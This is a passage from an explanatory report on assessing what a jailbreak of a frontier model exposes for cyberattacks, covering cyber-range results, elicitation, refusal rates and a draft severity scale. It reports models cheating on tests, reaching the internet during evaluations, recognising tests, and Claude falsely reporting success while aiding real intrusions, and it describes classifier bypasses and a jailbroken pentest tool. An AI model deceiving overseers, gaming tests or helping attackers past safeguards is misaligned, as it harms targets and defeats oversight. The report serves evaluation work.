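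Mythos Preview is also an older model than Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at chaining vulnerabilities, the April results show the minimum capability that a complete bypass of Fable 5 could have exposed. A narrow bypass might expose none of that capability, so an assessor would have to test the bypassed model on tasks that require chaining.

A task that tests chaining should be impossible to complete with only one flaw. In the clinic's case, the tester could build a copy of the server with both the photo flaw and the operating system flaw, then ask the model to retrieve the patient database. If the model succeeds, the tester repairs one flaw at a time and runs the same attack again. If the attack still works after either repair, it didn't need both flaws. The tester could also run the task after telling the model about both flaws, then one, then neither,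 which would show whether it struggles to combine flaws or to find them.

### What steps and repeated tries do to a score

Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another no more or less likely, the chance of completing all ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

Now suppose the attacker can make ten independent tries at the whole attack, each with that 35% chance. The chance that at least one works is

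1 − (1 − 0.35)^10 ≈ 0.99, or 99%

The same model could therefore score 90%, 35% or 99%. The 90% single-step score greatly overstates how often one attempt at the attack will succeed, while a patient attacker can do much better than the 35% single-try score. If the attacker can save their progress and retry only the step that failed, one retry per step raises the chance of completing the attack from 35% to about 90% (0.99^10).

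The steps of a real attack are rarely independent. Success at one step often makes success at the others more likely, because they all depend on understanding the target correctly. If the same 10% of attempts fail at every step, the whole attack works 90% of the time. But an early step can also make a later one fail, for example by crashing a program that the attacker needs. If a different 10% of attempts fail at each of ten steps, no attempt succeeds. So ten separate scores of 90% are compatible with anything from 0% to 90% for the full chain. Multiplying the scores gives the right answer only if the tester measures each step from the state the earlier steps leave behind, and testing the whole chain is usually simpler.

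A model's success rate on one try doesn't show how many targets it would solve in ten, because repeated tries at the same target aren't independent. For example, two models could each solve 35 of 100 targets on the first try. If one has a 35% chance on every target each time, it would solve about 99 within ten tries. The other might solve the same 35 every time and be unable to solve the rest, so its total would still be 35 after ten tries.

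Wang and colleagues gave each model one try per task and extended the time limit from two hours to six for two models. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. This suggests that Opus 4.6, unlike Mythos Preview, had reached the limit of its ability, although extra time isn't the same as extra tries. An assessor should therefore repeat the test on each target and report how many targets the model solves at least once, as well as its average success rate.

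The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the target. A failed exploit may crash the clinic's server and alert its contractor, which could end the attack after one attempt. With software that anyone can install, such as Linux or Firefox, the attacker can fail many times on their own computer and use only the working version against the target. The clinic's booking site is custom software, so the attacker would need to get a copy before practising this way.

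## Testing a complete autonomous attack

An attacker who takes over the dental clinic's web server may still have much to do before reaching its patient records. The records might be on another computer, behind a password that only the practice manager uses. The attacker would then have to explore the network, work out which computer holds the records, find a way onto it and copy the data out. A test of one exploit, or even a chain of exploits, usually ends before this work begins.

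Evaluators test the rest of the attack on a cyber range, which is an isolated practice network. They give the model a computer on the network, ordinary hacking tools and a goal, then leave it to work alone for hours.

### What a range adds to an exploit test

AISI's early hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, self-contained puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

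On a range, the model has to keep to its goal for a long time. A long attack produces more text than a model can process at once, so AISI's testing software condenses the earlier history during the run. A password that the model finds in the first hour may not be useful until the ninth, so the model has to keep track of both the password and what it was looking for.

The model also has to recover from errors. If the practice manager's password has expired, a competent attacker looks for another account. A weak model may try the same password forty times, or wrongly conclude that it got in and continue. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that until late 2025 many models stopped making progress early in a run because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long periods.

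Moving from one computer to the next, called lateral movement, is a separate skill. The receptionist's computer might store a login for the clinic's file server, and the file server might be the only machine allowed to contact the database. The model has to choose where to go next without knowing which computers lead to the database.

### Scoring a run

The range with the longest public record is The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network. It has about 20 computers in four sections, and the goal is to steal data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones to track progress.

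Testers report the average number of steps completed and the number of runs in which the model finished the whole attack. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish. The number of complete runs is closer to what an attacker cares about, although an attacker who gets only halfway may already have stolen something valuable.

The two scores can give different impressions of the same runs. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs in April 2026 and finished three of them. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the difference between the two models' averages came from the three runs that Mythos Preview finished.

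Steps also differ in difficulty, so completing 16 of 32 doesn't mean a model is halfway to completing the attack. One hard step can stop a model that could complete the later ones. When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ran The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a stall could mean the model lacked the skill for that step or couldn't sustain a long plan. A tester could investigate by restarting the model just past the step where it stalled. If it then completes the next ten steps, that step was probably the problem.

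A model can finish a run without doing what the tester intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking capability. Someone therefore has to read the record of a successful run to check that the model attacked the network instead of exploiting a mistake in the test.

### Computing budget and number of tries

Testers measure a model's computing budget in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds three points, the next three points require another 20 million tokens, and the three after that require another 40 million.

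A tester can spend a budget on one long run or several short ones. Short runs give the model fresh starts, which help when it tends to choose a bad direction early. But some attacks take longer than a short run allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each would therefore have failed, while a single run of 100 million might have succeeded. A range score means little without the budget per run, because a low score may only show that the budget was too small.

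Irregular has proposed a measure that takes account of both the budget and the failures:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successful attempts

AISI paid roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6. At that price, a model that finishes three runs in ten would cost about $283 per completed attack. Opus 4.6 had not finished any, so ten runs would have cost about $850 without a completed attack.

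Range runs are long and expensive, so testers usually do only about ten per model, which leaves the true success rate very uncertain. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. The Decoder reported GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones as two completions in ten runs, and AISI later reported three in ten, but that difference is far too small to show any improvement.

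### AISI's results in spring 2026

AISI published its first range results in March 2026. It tested seven models on two ranges, and none finished either one. The second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did three times. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access.

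In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Both versions had the same name. An assessor who relied on the April figures in May would have underestimated the model, so range results should be reported with the exact model version as well as the date.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reported these results, is better known for estimating how quickly models are improving. AISI recorded how long each task in a set of hacking tasks takes a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

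In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(t ÷ d)

A horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was too early to tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

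The direction of the trend is well supported, but its exact rate is not. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure the model's limit. The rate also depends on the token budget, which AISI held at 2.5 million per task to keep results comparable over time. However, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data on general software work from the research organisation METR implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

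The estimate comes from the shorter, self-contained tasks because AISI had only two ranges at the time. A long horizon on those tasks doesn't guarantee that a model can finish an attack. Mythos Preview never failed the longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, but the newer version failed four of its ten runs on The Last Ones, even with a budget 40 times as large. That range is longer, at about 20 hours, and involves many more computers.

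### Zero Energy

By late 2026 AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the network's security architecture.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
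| Way through the network | AISI planted one | AISI planted none |
| Goal | Steal data from a protected database | Gain administrative control of the research systems |
| Defences | Weak, with no defensive tools | Automated protection software, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic |
| People or AI systems responding to the attack | None | None |

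The most important change is that Zero Energy has no planted attack route. A model can succeed on The Last Ones by finding weaknesses that AISI put there deliberately, but for Zero Energy, AISI followed standard defensive practice and did not know in advance how an attacker would get through.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models reached the goal in every run they completed. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, gave them the goal, and provided no human help along the way.

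| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
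| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. News reports tended to cite GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run instead, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

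Some coverage also contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it. Nobody has published how long human experts take to attack Zero Energy, so we don't know how much faster the models were than people.

AISI saw the models form theories about how the network's defences worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools when the standard ones failed. It had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges. This behaviour suggests that the models were doing more than recalling familiar attacks, though earlier models may have had no reason to try it on ranges with planted weaknesses.

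Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. But every run was against the same network, so the results don't measure how often the model would succeed against others.

Testing on a single network can also make progress look more sudden than it was. If a model is slightly too weak for one essential part of the attack, it fails every time, and a slightly better model may succeed every time. Irregular runs a separate set of end-to-end attack scenarios, which test planning and recovery from failures, and reports that the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a big improvement in a few months, but much smaller than a jump from 0% to 100%. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy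 with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The results support OpenAI's ratings of its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had judged unable to attack well-defended targets by itself, failed on Zero Energy. OpenAI places both Astra models in "Critical", its highest risk category for hacking. One criterion for that category is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

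AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results don't show whether a complete bypass of Fable 5 would give an attacker the same ability.

### What ranges leave out

Most companies' networks are messier than any range, with old servers that people are afraid to switch off, employees who reuse passwords, and accounts that should have been closed years ago. Zero Energy has no real users and no such clutter. It is also small and keeps everything on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. These differences could make a real network easier or harder to attack, since a bigger and untidier network has more ways in but is also harder to navigate.

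Active defenders matter more. The Last Ones had no security team, so setting off alarms had no consequences for a model. Zero Energy's protection software can block suspicious activity automatically, but no person or AI system watched the alerts and responded. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once somebody started looking for them. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice.

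Real security teams don't always notice attacks, however. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had human experts attack two consenting critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the experts gained control of the whole network domain in both, and that only one organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion. A range without defenders may be a fairly realistic model of the other organisation.

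Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended, partly because a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The models still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore good evidence of how well models can move through a network, but weak evidence of whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

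AISI had also turned off some Windows security features, including ones that protect stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with current updates and those features running might have resisted the attack for longer, but many companies have neither.

Better ranges can reduce these gaps but probably not close them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a safe test can't perfectly reproduce a military network or a real crisis and shouldn't try to. A range can't include real employees' email or a real hospital's equipment without putting them at risk.

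AISI ran these models without their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the safeguards hold back, but not how much of it a particular bypass would release. An attacker using the public version would need a bypass that kept working through the whole attack. A typical run uses tens of millions of tokens, which would give the classifiers and the developer's account monitoring many chances to detect the attack. A bypass that reliably produces one forbidden answer could still fail before the attack was complete.

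An assessor could test the model on a range first with the safeguards off and then with the bypass against working safeguards, the same comparison OpenAI made on CyberGym. Suppose the model finishes all 12 runs without safeguards. If it finishes 11 with the bypass, the bypass has exposed the ability to carry out the complete attack. If the safeguards stop every run within the first few steps, the bypass has exposed much less, though an attacker might still be able to do the blocked steps by hand and let the model do the rest.

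### Attacks on real targets

That division of labour has already happened. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases.

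Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data, at a pace no human team could match. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in.

The 80% to 90% figure refers to the amount of work, not its difficulty. A model can send thousands of commands while a person makes five decisions, and the attack may still depend on those five. So it is evidence that Claude could do most of the steps, but not that it could have run the campaign alone.

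Claude also falsely claimed success. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. On a range, the tester can easily verify whether the model reached the goal, and a false claim counts as a failed run. In a real attack, a false claim may waste hours of the attacker's time or lead to detection when they try a made-up password.

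Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Critics also pointed out that the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools and broke into few of their targets.

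The lack of published evidence is a serious weakness. Only Anthropic could see the logs, so nobody else can check the percentage. But AISI's later tests make the general picture plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that autumn, completed some of The Last Ones but never all of it. Models at about that level could well have done most of the routine work, with people stepping in where the models would otherwise have stalled.

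A model can be dangerous before it can finish a range, because a range measures what the model does unaided and an attacker can help it. According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

A commercial attack tool is a much weaker case. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal who advertised the tool on a forum in June 2026. The tool, AI Pentest Checker, scans websites for vulnerabilities. It uses Claude Opus 4.8, with its refusals bypassed, to work on the most serious flaws, the model GLM-5 to write reports on how to exploit them, and 14 conventional scanning programs. The seller claimed it could scan a website and produce a report in under ten minutes.

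The tool shows that criminals think a bypassed model is worth building into a product, but not that the product can carry out an attack. The advertised output is a report, and a person or another program would still have to break in, move through the network and steal something. Ten minutes is also very short compared with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed on its fastest run, although the two jobs are so different that the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the tool attempts.

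All the performance claims come from the seller, who had reason to exaggerate, and Mascellino's account includes no confirmed victims. Even if the tool works as advertised, Claude's contribution is unclear, because ordinary scanners can find many website flaws without AI. If the tool did equally well in a baseline test with an open-weight model in place of Claude, the bypass would have added little beyond a well-known name to use in marketing.

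*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. This is more direct evidence that skills measured in tests can carry over to real systems.

Martin adds that, as of late September, nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes that companies were releasing. That is some reassurance about how criminals were using the models available at the time, but less about Zero Energy, which AISI reported on more than two months later. The NCSC responded to AISI's result with a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their defences without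 waiting for attacks to increase.

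## Finding out whether the test has understated the capability

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but AISI left open whether more time, more tokens or different instructions would have changed the result. Any low score on a hacking test could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the tester didn't bring it out.

A test that underestimates the bypassed model can make a dangerous bypass look harmless. If it underestimates the unrestricted model, the comparison leaves out some hard tasks that model could have solved, and those tasks are the best evidence of whether the bypass has exposed anything special.

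### Refusals counted as failures

A model that declines a task usually gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused every task on a hacking benchmark called RemoteExploitBench, even with the settings meant for approved defenders. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built on the same model, completed 95%. A tester with only Astra would have recorded 0% and might have concluded that the model couldn't do this kind of work.

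Some of the 95% may come from Cyber's extra security training, which could have improved its skill as well as reduced its refusals. But Cyber beat Astra by only about eight percentage points on OpenAI's test with web applications, and an advantage of that size would explain very little of a 95-point gap.

A tester who has only the refusing model can still work out how much the refusals might be hiding. The score without refusals must lie between

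solved ÷ all tasks and (solved + refused) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, fails 15 and refuses 40. Without refusals, it would score between 45% and 85%. A tester could ignore the refused tasks and report 45 out of 60, or 75%, but that assumes the model would do equally well on the tasks it refused. Models tend to refuse the tasks that look most like attacks, and those may be harder than the rest. For Astra on RemoteExploitBench, the range is 0% to 100%, so the result can't be used to estimate its skill.

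Refusals are easy to miss in long tests. A model that declines to continue at step 12 of an attack gets the same partial score as one that got stuck there. Someone has to read the record of the run and count separately the tasks the model solved, failed or declined, and those a classifier blocked.

A tester with approved access to a model may still be refused too often to measure its capability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of advanced security requests. It responded to 2% with Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's access tiers for approved defenders, while GPT-5.6 Cyber responded to 95%. A tester with Daybreak Blue would therefore have learned almost nothing about Sol's ability to do advanced security work. The figures count responses, not correct answers, so they don't show that Cyber was more skilled.

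For this reason, evaluators ask developers for versions with reduced refusals. The simplest change is to switch off the classifiers around the model, which OpenAI says AISI did in its cyber range tests "to measure underlying capability". But the model's training may still make it refuse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some dual-use work when the system's outer guardrails are off, and the company trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to refuse less. Testers should still check for refusals when only the classifiers are off.

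A score from a version with reduced refusals is still only a ceiling for what a bypass of the same model could expose.

### Too small a budget

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. If they stop the model too early, give it too few tries or supply poor tools, its score will be too low even if it never refuses.

In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular measured the effect of stopping attempts early. They ran models released through November 2025 on private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. At AISI, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators typically allow.

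The larger budget was not very expensive. An AISI run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run for easy tasks and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. Evaluators set low limits because they run many tasks many times. At an average of $10 per run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $10,000. An attacker has only one target to pay for, so they may be able to afford a larger budget per run than evaluators can.

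The token budget has a larger effect on estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI later recalculated its 80% time horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours, and the best models' horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14.

The increase is so large because longer tasks need more computing. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A model may easily solve the ten-minute tasks but run out of tokens on every ten-hour one, so its skill appears to end somewhere in between.

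The token budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. For models released in the year before AISI's analysis, the time horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months on the smaller budget, it would double about every three months on the larger one.

The clearest sign that the token budget is too small is that the score is still rising when the test stops. Suppose a model has solved 30 of 100 tasks after 10 million tokens, 40 after 20 million and 50 after 40 million, when the tester ends the run. The final 50% is a lower bound, since another doubling of the budget might well add more. If the model had solved 50 tasks by 10 million tokens and no more by 40 million, the tester could be much more confident that it had reached its limit.

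Testers can check whether a test has understated a model's capability by publishing its scores across a range of computing budgets instead of a single score. OpenAI did something similar in its preview safety report for GPT-5.6, showing how scores change with the amount of reasoning the model does. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest one that gives an informative result. It would identify that budget by checking whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

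A larger token budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. A substantially larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Most successes across the tests came well before 2.5 million tokens, and the choice of benchmark affected the results most. The study appeared in January 2026, so its models were probably older than many that AISI has tested since, and AISI found that older models gained less from larger budgets.

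*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a cheap way to measure how budget affects scores. The researchers let each model finish its run, then worked out what its score would have been if they had stopped it after spending $0.80. On Cybench, scores rose with the budget, though very unevenly. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, extra spending and tool use did not meaningfully improve scores. The method can only estimate scores for budgets smaller than the one used in the run. It also assumes that the model would have worked the same way if it had known it had less to spend.

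Extra computing may help hacking more than defence because a model can often check its own work when hacking. An exploit for the dental clinic's photo program either runs the attacker's commands or doesn't, so the model can detect a failure and try something else. A model looking through the clinic's records for signs of a break-in gets no such signal when it reaches the wrong conclusion. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can test its work, as in coding and hacking, and helps little when feedback is weak. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

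### Too few tries and poor tools

A handful of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds on 26% of independent tries has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten straight failures therefore make a success rate much above 26% unlikely, but they don't rule out a rate of 10%, which would be enough for an attacker who can make a few dozen tries.

If a model solves a task only once in many attempts, the tester may have stopped too soon on other tasks. The tester can check this by running more attempts on the tasks the model has never solved. AISI acknowledges that its own samples were large enough to show that a bigger budget helps but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

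Poor tools are harder to detect from a score. A model might fully understand the clinic's network but fail because the test computer lacks a common scanning program, or because the testing software discarded a password the model had found an hour earlier. The tester can usually find this kind of failure in the record of the run. The tester can then fix the problem and run the same model again, and any improvement must come from the better tools or from luck.

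AISI can't say exactly how much of the improvement in its March study came from the software that condensed the models' earlier work, and how much from the models themselves. But models with the same kind of software benefited to different degrees, so the models' own ability mattered.

Some evaluators go further and let the model find its own tools. According to OpenAI, AISI deliberately gave the company's models internet access in some range tests because a real attacker would have it. This carries risks, and OpenAI described this testing as one of several incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during outside evaluations with reduced safeguards. A tester may therefore have good reasons to isolate a model, but should report that real attackers would have more help.

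### What a search that finds nothing supports

A short search for bypasses may also end before anyone finds a broad one. People usually find narrow bypasses first, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, because a narrow bypass only has to get one kind of request through.

Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in Anthropic's bug bounty without finding a universal bypass. We can estimate roughly what this rules out. Suppose testers find universal bypasses at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

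e^(−1,000λ)

This falls to 5% when λ is about 0.003, or one bypass every 333 hours. So the search is decent evidence that a universal bypass would take testers like these more than about 333 hours on average, but it doesn't show that none exists. If 100 equally skilled attackers each spent a 40-hour week on the problem, or 4,000 hours in total, they would be expected to find about 12 bypasses at the upper limit of λ.

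The calculation treats every hour as equal, which can overstate how thorough the search was. A beginner repeating well-known tricks for 500 hours may learn less than an expert does in a day. AISI reportedly made progress towards a universal bypass of Fable 5 in a brief initial test, though it might have got stuck soon afterwards without finding one. But if skilled testers are still making progress when their time runs out, their result is a lower bound on what they could achieve with more time, as is a score that is still rising.

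Testers' access also matters. When AISI found universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 within hours, it could see what the classifiers had flagged. The 1,000 hours of testing would be stronger evidence if we knew how many of the testers were experts and what they could see of the safeguards. A finding of no bypasses is most informative when the developer also reports who searched, for how long, with what access and how close they came to finding one.

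The best check is to keep searching for bypasses. After Fable 5 launched, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws, so that people could submit possible cyber bypasses. This brings in people with new ideas, although criminals have no reason to report what they find.

Anthropic also checked recent customer use of the model for bypasses. SecurityWeek reports that the review found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is useful evidence about obvious misuse, but a review can find only what the reviewers and their software recognise. A bypass that disguised an attack well enough to get past the classifiers might also look ordinary in the records.

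### Tests the model recognises, and requests that add up

A model that works out that it is being tested may refuse more often or put in less effort, in which case the test understates what an attacker could get from it. The test can also overstate this, because a model that realises the dental clinic is fictional may agree to an attack it would refuse to carry out on a real one.

The most direct sign is a remark in the model's reasoning that the situation looks like a test. A model can recognize a test without writing that down, so the tester should also run the same task in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one. If the model does much worse in one setting, the lower score probably doesn't reflect its full ability. OpenAI (2026) refers to findings on test recognition in the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model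 is reliable.

Tests can also miss harm that builds up over several requests. A tester who grades each conversation separately might find ten harmless answers that together solve most of an attacker's problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, discusses harm that emerges from the broader context instead of from an explicit request. Little published research measures how often this happens with hacking.

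One sign that the test has understated the capability is that someone has achieved more with the model's help than any single answer would explain. A tester can check this by grading the finished job instead of the separate answers, then having the same person repeat the job with a weaker model to see how much of the result came from the person's own skill.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Assuming that every bypass exposes everything the model can do protects against a dangerous surprise, but it also has drawbacks. The assumption is appealing because so many errors make a score too low. Officials came close to making it in June, when they judged Amazon's bypass by the abilities of Mythos 5.

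Much of the burden of refusals falls on defenders, as it did when the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 began flagging more harmless requests. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The clinic's IT contractor may be unable to get help with a repair because a thief might ask a similar question. Attackers may lose less, since some can turn to open-weight models.

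Refusing more requests doesn't make defenders' work less urgent, either. OpenAI argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare for AI-driven attacks, and gives this as its reason for expanding their access to its models. The argument is reasonable, though OpenAI benefits commercially from wider access. If a safeguard delays attackers by a week but defenders by a month, it could leave the clinic less safe.

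Assuming the worst also makes every bypass look critical. A bypass that gets Fable 5 to explain a well-known flaw would receive the same rating as one that lets it carry out a whole attack, because both involve the same model. A developer with 50 reports could not tell which bypass to fix first. The assumption also gives testers less reason to investigate, because no result could lower the rating.

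Underestimating the danger could be much worse than overestimating it, because a few weeks of annoying refusals are easier to repair than an attack on a hospital. This is a strong reason for caution while nobody knows what a bypass exposes, particularly with a model as capable as Mythos 5, but a much weaker reason to stay at the highest level of alarm once testing is possible.

Testing one bypass is fairly cheap. At the average price AISI paid in its March study, ten long attempts at a hacking task would cost about $100. Ten runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $1,700 at the median price. Outsiders would also need the developer's help to get a version with reduced refusals, and experts would need time to read the results. But this is a small burden compared with taking a model away from all its users for nearly three weeks.

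## Rating the severity and deciding how to respond

During the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor and officials called it a national security threat, but they had no agreed scale for comparing those judgements. Other developers are likely to face the same problem. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. If people will keep finding bypasses, developers need a way to tell which ones require immediate action.

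### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It outlined the scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft in early July, after Fable 5 came back. The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

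An assessor scores the bypass on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert has to pick out the few outputs that work | The output is as good as a domain expert's, or greatly speeds up an expert's work |
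| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores 0 | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

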